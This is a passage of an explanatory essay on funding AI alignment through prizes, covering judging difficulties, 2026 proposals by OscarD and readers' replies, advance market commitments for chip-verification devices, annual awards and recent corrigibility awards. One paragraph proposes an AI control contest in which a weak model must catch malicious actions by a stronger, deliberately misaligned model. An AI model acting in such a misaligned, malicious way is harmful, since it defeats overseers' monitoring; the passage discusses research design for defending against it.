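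A prize for solving the whole problem would have to rely on judges. Some people have suggested paying it only if both Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another of the field's best-known researchers, approve the solution. Both approvals would be hard to get, since the two disagreed for years about whether one of Christiano's own proposals was promising. But a contest for a thousand researchers needs a standard that all of them can see is fair, and an entrant who failed to convince both judges would have no way to tell whether the solution or the judges were at fault.

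Rethink Priorities suggested three checks before launching a prize. Nearly all alignment researchers should accept the question, a survey of the intended entrants should show that they like it, and someone highly sceptical of alignment prizes should look for faults in it. No target in the table would clearly pass. ELK probably comes closest, but researchers disagree about whether a worst-case solution is necessary.

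Prize criteria are easier to write in other fields. In November 2026 the start-up Discovered Materials offered $1 million for five problems in materials science, including $400,000 for explaining a family of superconductors. Hindustan Times' *IIT Madras alumni-founded AI startup offers up to $1 million* reports that the company will pay only for solutions that meet stated scientific criteria. Before the launch, the company let advanced AI agents work on the problems for several days, and they made little progress. An alignment sponsor could run the same test at little cost, to reduce the risk of offering $100 million for a result that an AI company could produce in a week.

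### The proposals of 2026

In July 2026 OscarD made a new case for prizes, aimed at people who have become rich from AI. If a donor sets aside $10 million in shares for a prize and the shares double in value over three years, the prize can be $20 million, whereas the donor would have to pay a grant now. By then, advanced AI systems may be able to help with judging, which would save experts' time. Some researchers hesitate to take money directly from employees of AI companies, and a prize with clear criteria and independent judges would reduce that concern.

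A reader replied that the argument about investment returns works only if the funder expects to earn more than the researchers do. If everyone can double their money in a year, a researcher values £1 million today as highly as £2 million next year, so the larger prize is no more attractive. Most researchers do not earn such returns, so the argument partly holds, though not for those who lack the savings to wait.

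OscarD thought prizes would work best for technology to verify how people use AI chips, because engineers can specify what they need. For example, a sponsor could make an advance market commitment, which is a promise to buy a fixed number of devices that prevent a data centre from training new AI systems but let it run existing ones. The devices would support agreements about AI development but would not make any system aligned.

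OscarD was pessimistic about specifying a solution to alignment, or even to a narrow part of it, in enough detail for a technical prize. A donor could instead offer billions of dollars for solving alignment and let a diverse panel of safety researchers decide, with high certainty, whether someone had done it. OscarD doubted this was the best approach, because he expected progress to come in many small steps, and a single prize at the end would give nothing to the people who took the earlier ones.

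He saw more promise in AI control, which tries to keep a system from doing harm even if its goals are wrong. In one possible contest, entrants would use a weak model to supervise a stronger one that researchers had made misaligned. The supervisor would have to catch a minimum share of the malicious actions using a fixed amount of computing. Such a contest would be nearly as easy to score as the Trojan Detection Challenge, which also relies on planted misbehaviour. He warned that a popular method in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, may lose favour within a year, so a prize for improving it could become irrelevant.

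OscarD cared about publicity as much as the rules. He wanted entertaining problems and famous supporters, and half-seriously proposed a $1 billion "Amodei-Altman Alignment Award", named after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. Austin, the reader who had helped run an essay competition, replied that a large prize fund matters less than people think. He thought the book review contest on the blog Astral Codex Ten had been very good at finding talented writers, while some of Open Philanthropy's much larger prizes had produced less impressive work. He had become less keen on essay prizes since the days of the Future Fund, but still thought ambitious prizes were worth trying, particularly advance market commitments.

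Austin also liked the idea of a "Nobel prize" for AI safety. Each year a trusted panel would choose the best technical research, policy work and efforts to build the field. The honour would be the main reward, and it would help outsiders see which work the field respects. Chris Leong answered that money can help establish prestige. An award of $1 million a year for 20 years would cost $20 million, or 2% of the billion-dollar prize, and would not require anyone to define alignment. Jin and colleagues found that prizewinning topics grew, which gives some support to an annual award, at least once it is well known.

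A reader of OscarD's post on Substack made a more elaborate proposal, to pay for whatever had made the world go well. A jury would award $10 million for work done in a given year, and nine later juries would each award another $10 million for the same year. Judging ten years of work this way would take 100 awards and use up $1 billion over 20 years. Later juries could reward research that seemed unimportant at first, and no one jury would have much power. But a researcher could wait a decade for the final verdict, and the jurors would have to explain beforehand what they meant by the world going well.

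*Proposal for an AI Safety Prize* would have AI companies fund the prize, at about $2 million each if five took part. Three independent judges would divide the money, with an additional award for any idea that still worked for human-level AI within four years. The author expected the companies to welcome the good publicity. They may be willing to pay $2 million for it, since the sum is trivial for most of them, but their own researchers would also be among the most likely winners. OscarD suggested restricting some prizes to people outside the leading AI companies, partly because cash is a stronger incentive for academics and nonprofit staff.

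No alignment prize on the scale Karnofsky discussed appears to have been announced since OscarD's post. XPRIZE lists five competitions under way and four it is raising money for, none of them about AI alignment. The new alignment awards have been much smaller. Harms paid $27,000 in July 2026 and another $48,000 in September for existing research on corrigibility, divided among about two dozen people. The largest individual award described in the announcement's first entry was $14,000, to Rubi Hudson. Harms passed over famous contributors such as Christiano and Yudkowsky so that the money would go to active researchers who were not yet established.

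A very large prize also needs a sponsor whom people believe. In 2026 the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun created a mathematics prize, which he said was worth $1 million. Protos' *Winners of the Justin Sun Prize named… but still no prize* reports that only seven of the more than 1,000 listed problems are worth that much. Three people had solved six problems between them, and it was still unclear what they would receive or when.
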